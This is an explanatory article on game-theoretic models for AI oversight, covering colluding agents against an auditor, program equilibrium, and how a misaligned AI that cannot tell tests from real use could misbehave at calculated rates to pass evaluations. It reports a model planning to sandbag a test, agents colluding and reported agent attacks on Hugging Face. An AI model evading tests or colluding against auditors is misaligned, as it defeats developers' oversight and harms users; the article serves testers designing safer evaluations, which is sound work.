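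Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, give an algorithm that looks for any Nash equilibrium instead of the best one. The team members adjust their strategies in small steps to raise the payoff they can guarantee. When no small step helps, a linear program finds a strategy for the opponent that completes an approximate equilibrium. The algorithm runs in polynomial time unless the permitted error is extremely small. For exponentially small errors, the problem is complete for CLS, a class of search problems that lie in PPAD and can also be solved by repeatedly improving a score until no local change helps.

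However, the algorithm can return an equilibrium that is useless to an auditor facing many colluders. In the example, suppose both agents always use log 1 and the auditor always reads it. The agents get 0, and neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If each agent moves 1% of its probability to log 0, the payoff they can guarantee rises only to 0.0001, so a method that looks for small improvements can stop there. The auditor would conclude that the agents can never succeed, although they could guarantee 1/4 without a shared coin and 1/2 with one.

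Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that two agents against one are enough for CLS-completeness. They also constructed a game of this size whose only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities, so no solver can express it exactly in fractions.

Their result on symmetric equilibria covers games with three players on each side, in which the teams could swap places without changing the game. An equilibrium is symmetric if both teams play the same strategies, though teammates' strategies may differ from each other. Two teams that run the same learning algorithm from the same starting point always stay symmetric, so the result implies that no such algorithm can reliably reach an equilibrium in polynomial time unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

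This left open whether some asymmetric equilibrium might be easy to find. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) proved that finding even one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with only two players on each side. At this precision, these games are as hard as general-sum games, even though the teams are directly opposed. The problem stays PPAD-complete for larger teams when the payoffs are sums of two-player games. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) independently proved hardness for that case. Nobody knows whether allowing a constant error would make the problem easy.

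Adding a second auditor who acts independently makes it computationally hard to find even one equilibrium to moderate precision. If the two auditors can coordinate completely, they count as one opponent.

### Solving team games in practice

Column generation avoids listing all the joint plans. It starts with a few of them and repeats two steps.

1. A linear program finds the team's best mixture of the plans listed so far, together with the opponent's best strategy against those plans.
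2. The solver looks for the joint plan that does best against that strategy of the opponent, and adds it to the list.

If the list starts with "both use log 0", the auditor reads log 0. The team's best reply is "both use log 1". With both plans on the list, the linear program mixes them equally, and the auditor tosses a coin to choose which log to read. No other plan does better against her, so the process ends with the correct value of 1/2.

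In game trees, the second step is NP-hard, and solvers usually use integer-programming software for it. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) gives a version of this procedure that always finishes. If the solver stops early, the first step gives a lower bound on what the team can achieve and the second gives an upper bound.

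The other main method replaces the forgetful coordinator with one who never knew the private information. For two colluding poker players, this imaginary coordinator sees only the public bets. Before each move, the coordinator gives an instruction for every card the player might hold, such as "bet with a king, pass with anything else". If the player passes, the coordinator can rule out the king. The players can simulate this coordinator in their heads, provided they agreed on its strategy beforehand.

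The coordinator has perfect recall, so counterfactual regret minimisation works. Different histories often leave the coordinator with the same set of possible game states, and merging those histories gives a compact graph that Zhang, Farina and Sandholm call the team belief DAG (directed acyclic graph). If the original game tree has H nodes and at most b actions at each, each team's graph has at most H(b + 1)^(k+1) edges, where k measures how much private information the team's members don't share.

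Carminati and colleagues compared the two methods. The solving times they report are for reaching an error of one ten-thousandth and exclude setup time.

| Game | Nodes in tree | k | Belief graph | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leduc poker, two against one** | 1,299,005 | 4 | 25 seconds | More than 6 hours |
| **Liar's dice, three against three** | 524,225 | 6 | 4 seconds | Not tested |
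| **Kuhn poker, 8 cards, two against one** | 8,401 | 16 | 32 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| **Kuhn poker, 12 cards, two against one** | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 1.4 seconds |

The amount of private information matters more than the size of the tree. With 12 cards, the coordinator's first instruction alone has 2¹² = 4,096 possible versions. In May 2026, Carminati and colleagues used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that the running time must grow exponentially with k. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October, so that argument no longer holds, but the problem is still NP-hard.

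Basilico and colleagues used general-purpose global optimisation software to solve games given as payoff tables, where the colluding agents cannot correlate their actions. With two agents and one opponent, the software nearly always found the optimum for up to 15 actions each. For up to 130 actions each, the average solution was worth at least 70% of the software's upper bound.

### Agents that can read each other's code

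Team games assume the agents are loyal to one another. An auditor could try to divide them, as competition authorities do when they offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both report, while a lone reporter gets 4 and its silent partner 0. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other does, each agent gets more by reporting, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to report.

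The scheme can fail if the agents can read each other's code. Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium in 2004, in which each player chooses a program that receives the other's program as input. One such program, CliqueBot, stays silent if the other program is identical to itself and reports otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot get 3 each. An agent that switched to any other program would be reported and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

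CliqueBot fails to collude if the two programs differ by a single character. DupocBot is more flexible: it stays silent if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will stay silent towards it, and reports otherwise. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two DupocBots both stay silent if the maximum length is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's.

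Real agents rarely see each other's full code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. For example, an agent might know only that its partner belongs to the same model family. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and also led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs became more common.

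These results show that transparency makes collusion possible but not certain, because both agents reporting is still an equilibrium even when they can read everything. But agents may be loyal to each other even when their incentives don't support it. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, apparently against their individual interests.

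### Which way the error runs

An auditor who assumes that the agents can't correlate their choices may badly underestimate what they can achieve, and will never overestimate it. In the example with two logs, she would expect them to succeed at most a quarter of the time, but a secret coin would let them succeed half the time. With four agents and ten logs, her estimate could be too low by a factor of a thousand.

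The lower figure is unsafe to rely on even if the agents have no shared coin. It is the most they can guarantee themselves without knowing the auditor's strategy, and doesn't measure what she can hold them to. Suppose she reads log 0 60% of the time and the agents discover this. Both can then always use log 1 and succeed 60% of the time without randomness. For any fixed strategy of hers, some single joint plan is a best reply, so a team that knows her strategy doesn't need correlation. The lowest success rate she can guarantee holding the agents to is therefore the correlated value, whether or not they can correlate.

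If the correlated value is too hard to compute in a large game tree, an analyst can assume that the agents communicate freely and privately throughout the game. Linear programming then gives an upper bound on the correlated value in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The bound may be too pessimistic, because under this assumption every agent can act on what the others have seen, but it covers everything a team could do with a plan agreed in advance.

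## Testing an AI that cannot tell a test from real use

Before releasing an AI, developers usually run it on many test tasks. The runs resemble colluding agents that can't communicate, because they share a goal but no run has information about what the others did. If the tests look exactly like real work, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its developer's) has to decide how to behave without being able to tell whether the task is a test.

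Game theorists model this AI as a single player with imperfect recall, meaning that it forgets something it did or knew earlier. It has an extreme form of imperfect recall called absentmindedness, in which one course of play passes through the same information set more than once. Here, this means the AI can't tell its first test from its tenth, or either from real use.

In the simplest model, a tester runs k tests and releases the AI only if it behaves in all of them. The AI gets 1 if it is free to act and then misbehaves, and 0 otherwise. Every decision looks the same to it, so it misbehaves with the same probability p each time and expects

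p(1 − p)^k.

This is largest at p = 1/(k + 1).

| Tests | Best p | Chance of passing every test | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| **3** | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.105 |
| **10** | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.035 |
| **100** | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.004 |

An AI that can recognise tests behaves well in all of them, misbehaves afterwards and gets a payoff of 1. If an AI can't tell tests from real use, running more tests makes it misbehave less often but barely raises the chance of catching it, which never exceeds 63%.

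To earn more than 0, the AI has to randomise separately in each run. Always behaving earns 0, and so does always misbehaving. Tossing one coin and following the result in every run also earns 0, because the AI then either always behaves or always misbehaves. By contrast, a player with perfect recall that faces only chance never needs to randomise.

### Why the model of the AI matters

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to a coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests and then does 10,000 real tasks. The tester initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the tests, it would almost never pass them all, so a clean record would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

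A strategic assistant would write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It would have a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passed, it would then introduce about ten vulnerabilities in real use. After the same clean record, the probability that the assistant is misaligned is still about 27%.

Kovařík and colleagues argue that developers should design tests on the assumption that AIs may respond to them strategically. A system can respond this way without anything like intent. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Wilke and colleagues tried to breed digital organisms that did not replicate too fast, and got organisms that replicated slowly only during tests. Language models can also reason about tests explicitly. When the instructions implied that a high biology score would prevent deployment, Claude 3.7 planned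 to give some wrong answers, then decided that the situation was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly.

### What the AI gets for behaving

The simplest model assumes that the AI is indifferent between failing a test and passing, then behaving well after release. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose there are ten tests and misbehaving after release is worth 1 to the AI.

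| AI's payoff for behaving after release | Chance that it behaves in each run | Chance of passing all ten tests | Chance of passing and then misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 0.45 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| **0** | 0.91 | 39% | 3.5% |
| **0.1** | 1 | 100% | 0 |

An AI that would rather stay unreleased than behave is easy to catch. If it behaved more than half the time, release would be worse for it than staying unreleased, so it never does, and its chance of passing falls towards zero as tests are added. Chen and colleagues call this screening. In their model, an AI that gains even a little from behaving after release is harmless once there are at least nine tests, although the tester never finds out that it is misaligned. They call this effect on behaviour disciplining.

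A tester may want to release an AI that she knows is misaligned. Suppose the AI gets a payoff of 9 for misbehaving and −1 for behaving, while the tester gets 1 if it behaves and −1 if it doesn't. She can promise to release it if it behaves in at least a set share of a very large number of tests, with that share slightly below 90%. The AI will then behave about 90% of the time, and she expects about 0.8 from releasing it, compared with 0 from rejecting it.

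This works only if she can commit to the rule. If she expects the AI to behave 90% of the time, she would rather release it whatever the tests show, and an AI that foresees this will always misbehave. Without commitment, she can't do better than by rejecting every misaligned AI.

The tester could also keep the AI uncertain without erasing its memory, by secretly drawing a number of tests between 0 and 99 and releasing the AI if it behaves in all of them. In the first case in the table, an AI that remembers its earlier runs does best to misbehave on its first run, so it succeeds only if she draws 0, which happens 1% of the time. But if she draws 0, she has to release the AI without testing it. Chen and colleagues prove that if she can't commit to doing this, tests are useless against an AI with perfect recall.

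### Clues about tests and real use

Tests are rarely perfect copies of real tasks. Suppose the AI recognises nine tests out of ten but never recognises real use. If it behaves whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves with probability p otherwise, its expected payoff with k tests is p(1 − p/10)^k. With ten tests, its highest expected payoff is 0.35, ten times the highest it could get if it recognised none of them.

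Clues in real use cause a different problem. Suppose the AI never recognises a test but has a 5% chance of noticing that a task is real. With 19 or more tests, its best strategy is to behave unless it notices. It then passes every test and misbehaves 5% of the time after release, however many more tests the developer adds.

Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works if every clue the AI might see in real use also appears in the tests with at least some minimum probability. With enough tests, the tester then catches nearly every AI that would rather stay unreleased than behave. But she must be able to recognise misbehaviour, because, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, an AI that can do harm in ways she can't detect will pass any number of tests.

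### One AI as several players

When an AI with imperfect recall faces a strategic opponent, the game may have no Nash equilibrium. Suppose a single AI makes both choices of log in the earlier example with the auditor, but forgets its first choice before making the second.

Like the two agents without a shared coin, the AI can guarantee itself only 1/4, while the auditor can't hold it below 1/2. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, since in one the AI would get at least 1/2, because it plays a best reply to the auditor's strategy, and at most 1/4, because the auditor plays a best reply to the AI's strategy.

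Nash's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes players can randomise over complete plans, which would require the AI to remember the result of one coin toss for both choices. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether a game of this kind has even an approximate Nash equilibrium is complete for a class that most complexity theorists think is larger than NP.

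Researchers therefore often use a weaker concept, the multiselves equilibrium. It assigns the AI's choice at each information set to a separate self and requires only that no self can gain by changing its own choice. The forgetful AI in the example then counts as two players again, so every Nash equilibrium of the original team game is a multiselves equilibrium.

With absentmindedness, there are two ways to define what a self can change. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a different choice now affects only the current run. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a different choice now is evidence that the AI makes the same choice every time it is in this position.

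Suppose that one test precedes two real uses, and an attack needs the AI to misbehave in both. The AI gets 1 for a successful attack, 0.1 if it passes the test and behaves in both uses, and 0 otherwise. If it misbehaves with probability p each time, it expects

(1 − p) · [p² + 0.1(1 − p)²].

If the AI always behaves, it gets 0.1. If it misbehaved in just one run, it would fail the test or ruin the attack, and get 0 in either case. Always behaving is therefore a CDT equilibrium. But it isn't an EDT equilibrium, because the AI would get 0.152 by misbehaving with a probability of about 65% in each run. A tester who found only the CDT equilibrium would conclude that the AI was safe, although its best strategy leads to a successful attack about 15% of the time.

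The best strategy for a single player is always an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that best strategies and EDT equilibria coincide if each player has only one information set, as in this example, and that EDT and CDT equilibria coincide in games without absentmindedness.

Even without absentmindedness, a multiselves equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad for the player. Suppose an AI chooses left or right twice, forgetting its first choice, and gets 100 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times and 0 otherwise. Choosing left twice is an equilibrium, because either self would lower the payoff from 1 to 0 by switching alone.

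### Where the AI thinks it is

To compare its options, an absentminded AI also needs beliefs about whether it is currently in a test. Philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs. The most famous example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and doesn't remember any earlier awakening. "Thirders" count awakenings and give a probability of 1/3 to the coin outcome that leads to a single awakening, while "halvers" give it 1/2.

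In the model with one test, an AI that misbehaves half the time always faces the test and reaches real use half the time. A thirder weights each position by how often the AI reaches it, so the probability that the AI is in real use is 1/3. A halver first gives probability 1/2 to the course of events that includes both the test and real use. If the halver then treats those two positions as equally likely, the probability of real use is 1/4.

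At p = 1/2, an AI using CDT and thirding expects 1/3 from misbehaving now. It also expects 1/3 from behaving, because there is a 2/3 chance that this is the test, and it would then misbehave in real use half the time. It is therefore indifferent, so p = 1/2 is an equilibrium, and it is also the AI's best strategy. With CDT and halving, misbehaving is worth 1/4 and behaving is worth 3/8, so the AI behaves more often. The same calculation gives the equilibrium p for each combination.

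| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| **EDT** | 0.59 | 0.50 |

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) therefore pairs CDT with thirding and EDT with halving. Under either pairing, the strategy that is best from the outset is always an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer might deliberately give an AI one of the other combinations, which can make it depart from its own best plan. In this example, doing so would reduce the chance of harm only from 25% to 24.3%.

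### How hard the AI's problem is

An AI's expected payoff is a polynomial in its action probabilities. Conversely, any polynomial in such probabilities is the expected payoff in some decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the AI's best strategy is therefore as hard as maximising a polynomial in many variables. The table shows how hard the problem is for a single player, with or without chance events.

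| Task | Inverse-polynomial error | Exponentially small error |
|---|---|---|
| **Decide whether any strategy reaches a given payoff** | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| **Find an EDT equilibrium, with a fixed number of actions per information set** | Polynomial time | PLS-complete |
| **Find a CDT equilibrium** | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

PLS is the class of search problems that a computer can solve by repeatedly making local improvements to a solution from a finite set, although this may take exponentially many steps. CLS contains the problems in both PLS and PPAD. If the number of actions is unlimited, no polynomial-time algorithm finds EDT equilibria, even with an inverse-polynomial error, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

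The problem in the first row is hard even if the player has only one information set and never makes more than a few moves. But *Imperfect-Recall Games* also gives a method that runs in polynomial time when the total number of actions is fixed. A tester who models a single choice between behaving and misbehaving can therefore closely approximate the AI's best strategy, even with a thousand tests. The problem becomes hard when there are many different scenarios, or many possible actions in each.

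In games with several players, a CDT equilibrium always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium of a payoff table. An EDT equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is as hard as deciding whether these games have a Nash equilibrium.

### What gradient methods find

For a single player, the CDT equilibria are exactly the strategies where no small change in the probabilities produces a first-order gain. Gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, search for such points, but these need not maximise the payoff. With two tests in the simplest model, always misbehaving earns the AI 0, its worst result. It is still a CDT equilibrium, because an AI that behaved once would fail the other test anyway. A gradient method would stay at this strategy only if it started there.

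In the example with two real uses, always behaving is a more serious trap because it is a true local maximum. A gradient method with small steps will end there if it starts with p below about 0.14, and will reach the best strategy from any higher starting point.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on 61 problems with up to 23 million positions. Some problems modelled AI testing with several scenarios, repeated tests and more than one real use. Others modelled searching for suitable candidates under privacy rules, and the rest were randomly generated. A commercial solver that guarantees the global optimum finished only 28% of them within the time limit.

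Regret matching, the rule that counterfactual regret minimisation applies at each information set in poker, did very well. On a testing problem with four million positions, the variant that Cepheus used took seven minutes, while ordinary gradient descent took 45. In every testing problem that the commercial solver finished, the faster methods found the same optimum as the solver.

The faster methods did less well on random problems. On one with 42,000 positions, their median results ranged from 0.55 to 0.65, while the commercial solver found a strategy worth 0.69 before it ran out of time.

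Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems where every method they tested is likely to fail badly. In one, the goal is to find the probability x that maximises (x¹⁰ − 0.1)²/0.1. The best answer is x = 1, with a value of 8.1, but from about 79% of random starting points the methods end at x = 0, with a value of 0.1. In another problem, regret matching's first step is so large that it lands on the worst possible strategy and stays there, while gradient descent can reach the best one.

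### What a tester can safely conclude

A strategy that a solver finds, like a trained attacker in Go, gives only a lower bound on what the AI can achieve. If the strategy is a local optimum, a test that looks safe against it may be unsafe against the AI's best strategy. Running the solver from more starting points can't rule this out.

A local optimum may still be a reasonable forecast for an AI whose behaviour changes gradually during training. In the example with two real uses, no small change would help an AI that starts out well behaved. An AI that can reconsider its whole policy could see that misbehaving 65% of the time is better, so the forecast becomes less reliable as AIs get better at planning.

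In simple models, the tester can avoid the question by calculating the highest possible chance of harm directly. In the example with two real uses, an attack succeeds with probability p²(1 − p), which is at most 4/27, or about 15%, for any p. With k tests and one real use, the chance that the AI passes and then misbehaves is below 0.37/k. For the coding assistant, this means an average of fewer than four vulnerabilities over 10,000 tasks, counting cases where it fails the tests as zero.

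These bounds hold whatever the AI's goals and decision theory, as long as it can't distinguish tests from real use. In models with many scenarios and actions, finding the largest possible harm can again be NP-hard. A global solver that stops early can still report a valid upper bound, but that bound may be too loose to show that the test is safe.

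## Language-model agents and games estimated from simulation

The payoffs in Chicken and Kuhn poker are specified in advance, but a company about to deploy a negotiating agent has no payoff table and may only be able to learn what two agents earn against each other by running them. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates the table from such runs. The analyst picks a few candidate strategies for each player, such as a language model with a particular prompt, simulates every combination many times, averages the payoffs and solves the resulting game. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the method to studies of automated bidding and pricing around 2000.

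### Growing the table

McMahan and colleagues introduced the double oracle method in 2003. Like column generation for colluding teams, it extends a payoff table by adding each player's best response to the current equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues discuss a small game in which both players have the same four strategies. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| Own strategy | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
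|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the analyst starts with strategy 1 alone.

1. Simulating 1 against itself gives each player 1. With only one strategy available, this is the equilibrium.
2. A search over all strategies finds that the best response to 1 is 4, which earns 4.
3. The analyst adds 4 and simulates the new pairings. Strategy 4 earns 4 against either strategy and strategy 1 earns only 1, so both players use 4 in the new equilibrium.
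4. The best response to 4 is 4 itself, so the process stops.

This is an equilibrium of the full game, although the table never included strategies 2 and 3. In rock-paper-scissors, the same process starts from rock, adds paper and then scissors, and ends with probability one third on each.

Most games have too many strategies for an exact search in step 2. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) replaced that search with reinforcement learning, in a method called policy-space response oracles. A neural network learns to play against the current equilibrium mixture and then becomes a new strategy in the table. The analyst can instead train it against all earlier strategies equally, which gives a form of fictitious play, or against only the latest, which gives ordinary self-play. Wellman and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which opponents are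 best to train against in a given game.

A language model can also write the new strategy as a program. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for 20 rounds, for rock-paper-scissors played in matches of 1,000 throws. They tested the results against 43 hand-written programs. The version that refined its code by evolutionary search won by about 50 points per match on average, and its worst result was a 25-point loss. The neural-network method lost by 109 points on average and by 423 at worst. People can read the programs to see what they do, but an opponent outside the 43 tested might beat them by more.

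### How many runs a table needs

Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that every estimated payoff û is within δ of the true payoff u. Expected payoffs under mixed strategies are weighted averages of table entries, so they are within δ too. Let σ be an equilibrium of the estimated game. If player i switches to a strategy s, then

uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ ûᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) + δ ≤ ûᵢ(σ) + δ ≤ uᵢ(σ) + 2δ.

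The middle step holds because no player can gain by deviating from σ in the estimated game. So σ is a 2δ-equilibrium of the true game if the players can use only the strategies in the table. By the same argument with the two games swapped, every equilibrium of the true game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the estimated one.

Safety claims depend on the second statement. To rule out a disaster in the true game, an analyst has to rule it out in every 2δ-equilibrium of the estimated game. Suppose simulations of Chicken give exactly the usual payoffs, with δ = 0.05, or 0.35 on the original scale of 7. The true payoffs could then be 0.35 instead of 0 for a crash, and 1.65 and 5.65 instead of 2 and 6 for yielding. In the mixed equilibrium of that game, the drivers crash 26% of the time, compared with 11% in the mixed equilibrium of the estimated game. With a tolerance of 2δ, the linear program for correlated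 equilibria guarantees only that they crash at most 48% of the time.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent runs is off by more than δ with probability at most 2e^(−2mδ²). Two players with ten strategies each have 100 cells and 200 payoffs. For 95% confidence in all of them at once, the 200 error probabilities should add up to at most 0.05, which requires

m ≥ ln(2 × 200/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²) = ln(8,000)/0.005 ≈ 1,797.

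That is about 1,800 runs per cell, or 180,000 in total. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) applies this reasoning to estimated games, and *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) gives algorithms with the same kind of guarantee. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs. Adding players increases the number even more. A game with five players and ten strategies per player has 100,000 cells and needs about 336 million runs.

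Some simulations are slow. In a supply-chain game that Wellman and colleagues describe, one run took seven hours of processor time, so 180,000 runs would take a single processor about 144 years. Correcting each result for how favourable the simulated demand had been let researchers cut the number of runs by up to half. Other methods stop sampling cells that are unlikely to affect any equilibrium.

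The formulas also overestimate the error. For a small auction with payoffs spanning a range of 28, Wellman and colleagues ran only 20 simulations per cell. The theory gave a nearly useless guarantee that the error was at most about 5.6, yet a player could gain only 0.01 by deviating from the estimated equilibrium in the true game. They note that the small gain may be partly due to luck.

### Dialogues with too few turns

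Studies can fall far short of these numbers in practice. In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) had language models play a phone scammer and a "baiter", who pretends to be a victim to waste the scammer's time. On each turn, the scammer chose one of ten tactics, such as urgency or a claim of authority, and the baiter one of ten replies, such as delay or pretended naivety. They ran 100 dialogues with each of three models, averaged the scammer's payoff for each pairing of tactic and reply, and solved the resulting table as a zero-sum game. Baiters that learned from earlier dialogues came 29% to 80% closer to the equilibrium mixture than baiters that did not adapt.

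But each model produced only 2,900 to 4,200 turns, an average of 29 to 42 per cell. Even if the turns were independent and evenly spread across cells, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that each estimated payoff was within about 0.31 to 0.38 of its true value on a scale from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 would take about 1,660 turns per cell.

The turns were also not independent, because the payoff on each turn counts all the card details the scammer has obtained so far. A tactic that baiters use late in a call can therefore look bad because of what happened earlier, so closeness to this equilibrium is weak evidence that a baiter plays well. DeepSeek's baiter won about 60% of its dialogues, which lasted 42 turns on average, and these outcomes are more direct evidence.

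### Strategies nobody simulated

More simulation runs cannot correct for a strategy that is missing from the payoff table. Suppose an analyst knows every payoff in the four-strategy game exactly and adds the strategies in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The equilibrium is first both players choosing 1, then both choosing 2, then both choosing 3. In the full game, a player could gain 3, 4 and 5 respectively by switching from these equilibria to strategy 4. The prediction therefore gets worse as strategies 2 and 3 are added, and becomes correct only when strategy 4 is included.

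Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects the equilibria of a restricted game with those of the full game, so confidence has to rest mainly on experiments. An exact best-response search would show whether an equilibrium of the restricted game is also an equilibrium of the full game, but a trained network or a program written by a language model may miss the best response. Its gain is therefore only a lower bound on what a player could gain by deviating, as with the attackers trained against Go programs. For language-model agents, the missing strategy could be a prompt that nobody tried or a skill that only the next model has.

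### Equilibria over prompts

Companies that deploy language models usually choose prompts, not individual actions. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) therefore defines an equilibrium in which no player can gain by changing its prompt, while the model that turns prompts into actions stays fixed. If each player has finitely many prompts and can randomise over them, Nash's theorem guarantees that such an equilibrium exists. Against a fixed opponent, a player limited to prompts cannot do better than one free to choose any mixture of actions, and it may do worse if its prompts cannot produce the mixture it needs.

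This can change a conclusion about safety. Suppose two companies each deploy a driver in Chicken. A driver told to be bold dares 90% of the time, and one told to be careful still dares 20% of the time. The expected payoffs are:

| Own prompt | Other driver is bold | Other driver is careful |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold** | 0.87 | 5.56 |
| **Careful** | 2.06 | 5.28 |

Pairing a bold driver with a careful one is an equilibrium over prompts, and they crash 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time. In Nash equilibria over actions, the drivers crash at most 11% of the time. The careful driver would do better by always yielding, but neither available prompt makes it do so.

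Other studies have built similar tables for different kinds of choices. In *CoopEval* (2026), each player chooses which language model will play for it. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let sellers choose a trained pricing policy and a rule for adapting it, and found that prices stayed high in some equilibria.

### Equilibria for a population of models

In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) computed equilibria for a population of models that run social-media accounts. Each model's strategy is a set of weights on human groups, and the model answers questions as a mixture, with those weights, of models trained on each group's answers. Its payoff rises with the size of the groups it represents, and falls if it mixes groups whose answers conflict or if it resembles the other accounts.

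With these payoffs, an equilibrium in which every account gives every group some weight is the solution to a set of linear equations. Solving them avoids the general difficulty of finding Nash equilibria, even for a large population.

Suppose there are four accounts and two groups, which make up 80% and 20% of the audience. With only two groups, the penalty for conflicting answers is the same whatever the weights, so we can ignore it. Let r be the importance of audience size relative to differing from the other accounts. In the equilibrium given by the equations, each account's weights on the two groups differ by 0.2r. If r is 2, every account gives the majority 70% and the minority 30%. If r is 5 or more, every account speaks only for the majority. Wang and colleagues call this political exclusion. They found that it could be worse with reasoning models, and that a platform could prevent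 it by changing what it rewards.

When r is 2, even this small example has a second kind of equilibrium, in which three accounts speak only for the majority and one speaks only for the minority. Solving the equations for the first kind does not find it. A bigger weakness is that Wang and colleagues chose the form of the payoffs instead of estimating it from accounts' behaviour, and deployed models do not choose such weights.

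In *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026), the models don't act themselves, but each advises its own share of the users on how to play. If the game is played once, the equilibria among the advisers produce exactly the same overall behaviour as the mixed Nash equilibria of the original game, so an analyst who knows the original equilibria does not need a new calculation.

### If equilibria are hard to find, will agents play them?

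Roughgarden gives some weight to the argument that agents will not quickly reach an equilibrium that no fast algorithm can find. The argument goes back to Gilboa and Zemel, and it treats computability as a minimum requirement for a plausible prediction.

Requiring only that each agent avoid its worst response, rather than play its best one, hardly makes the computation easier. *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) proves this for pure strategies in games whose payoffs are described by circuits, which keep the description short even with many players. A player is worst-responding if every other action would earn it strictly more. For any fixed number of actions per player, from two upwards, it is NP-complete to decide whether all the players can avoid this at once.

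A game may have no equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by choosing the other side.

A player with ten actions who knows what the others are doing can find the best one by trying all ten. The hard part is satisfying all the players at once, because a change by one player can make another's current action their worst. If the agents can't find a combination in which nobody is playing their worst action, then at every moment at least one of them would gain by switching to any other action, so it isn't obvious where their behaviour would settle.

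In potential games, which include many models of traffic, a single score rises whenever a player improves its own payoff. There is therefore always a combination of strategies in which no player uses its worst response to the others, but finding one is PLS-complete, so improving step by step may take exponentially long.

The problem becomes easy if some players may fail. A player who picks one of ten actions at random avoids its worst response at least 90% of the time, so repeated random guesses soon give a combination in which at least 90% of the players do. The same method finds a combination in which at least 10% of the players best-respond. Ahunbay and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any fixed share above 90% in the first case, or above 10% in the second, is NP-hard. They also describe network games, where each player's payoff depends only on its neighbours, in which it is easy to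 find a combination that lets every player avoid its worst response but hard to find a pure Nash equilibrium.

These results, like the earlier hardness results, describe the worst case. They don't apply to a ten-by-ten table estimated from simulations, which a computer can solve almost at once. The objection to such a table is instead that the real agents can choose from more than ten strategies.

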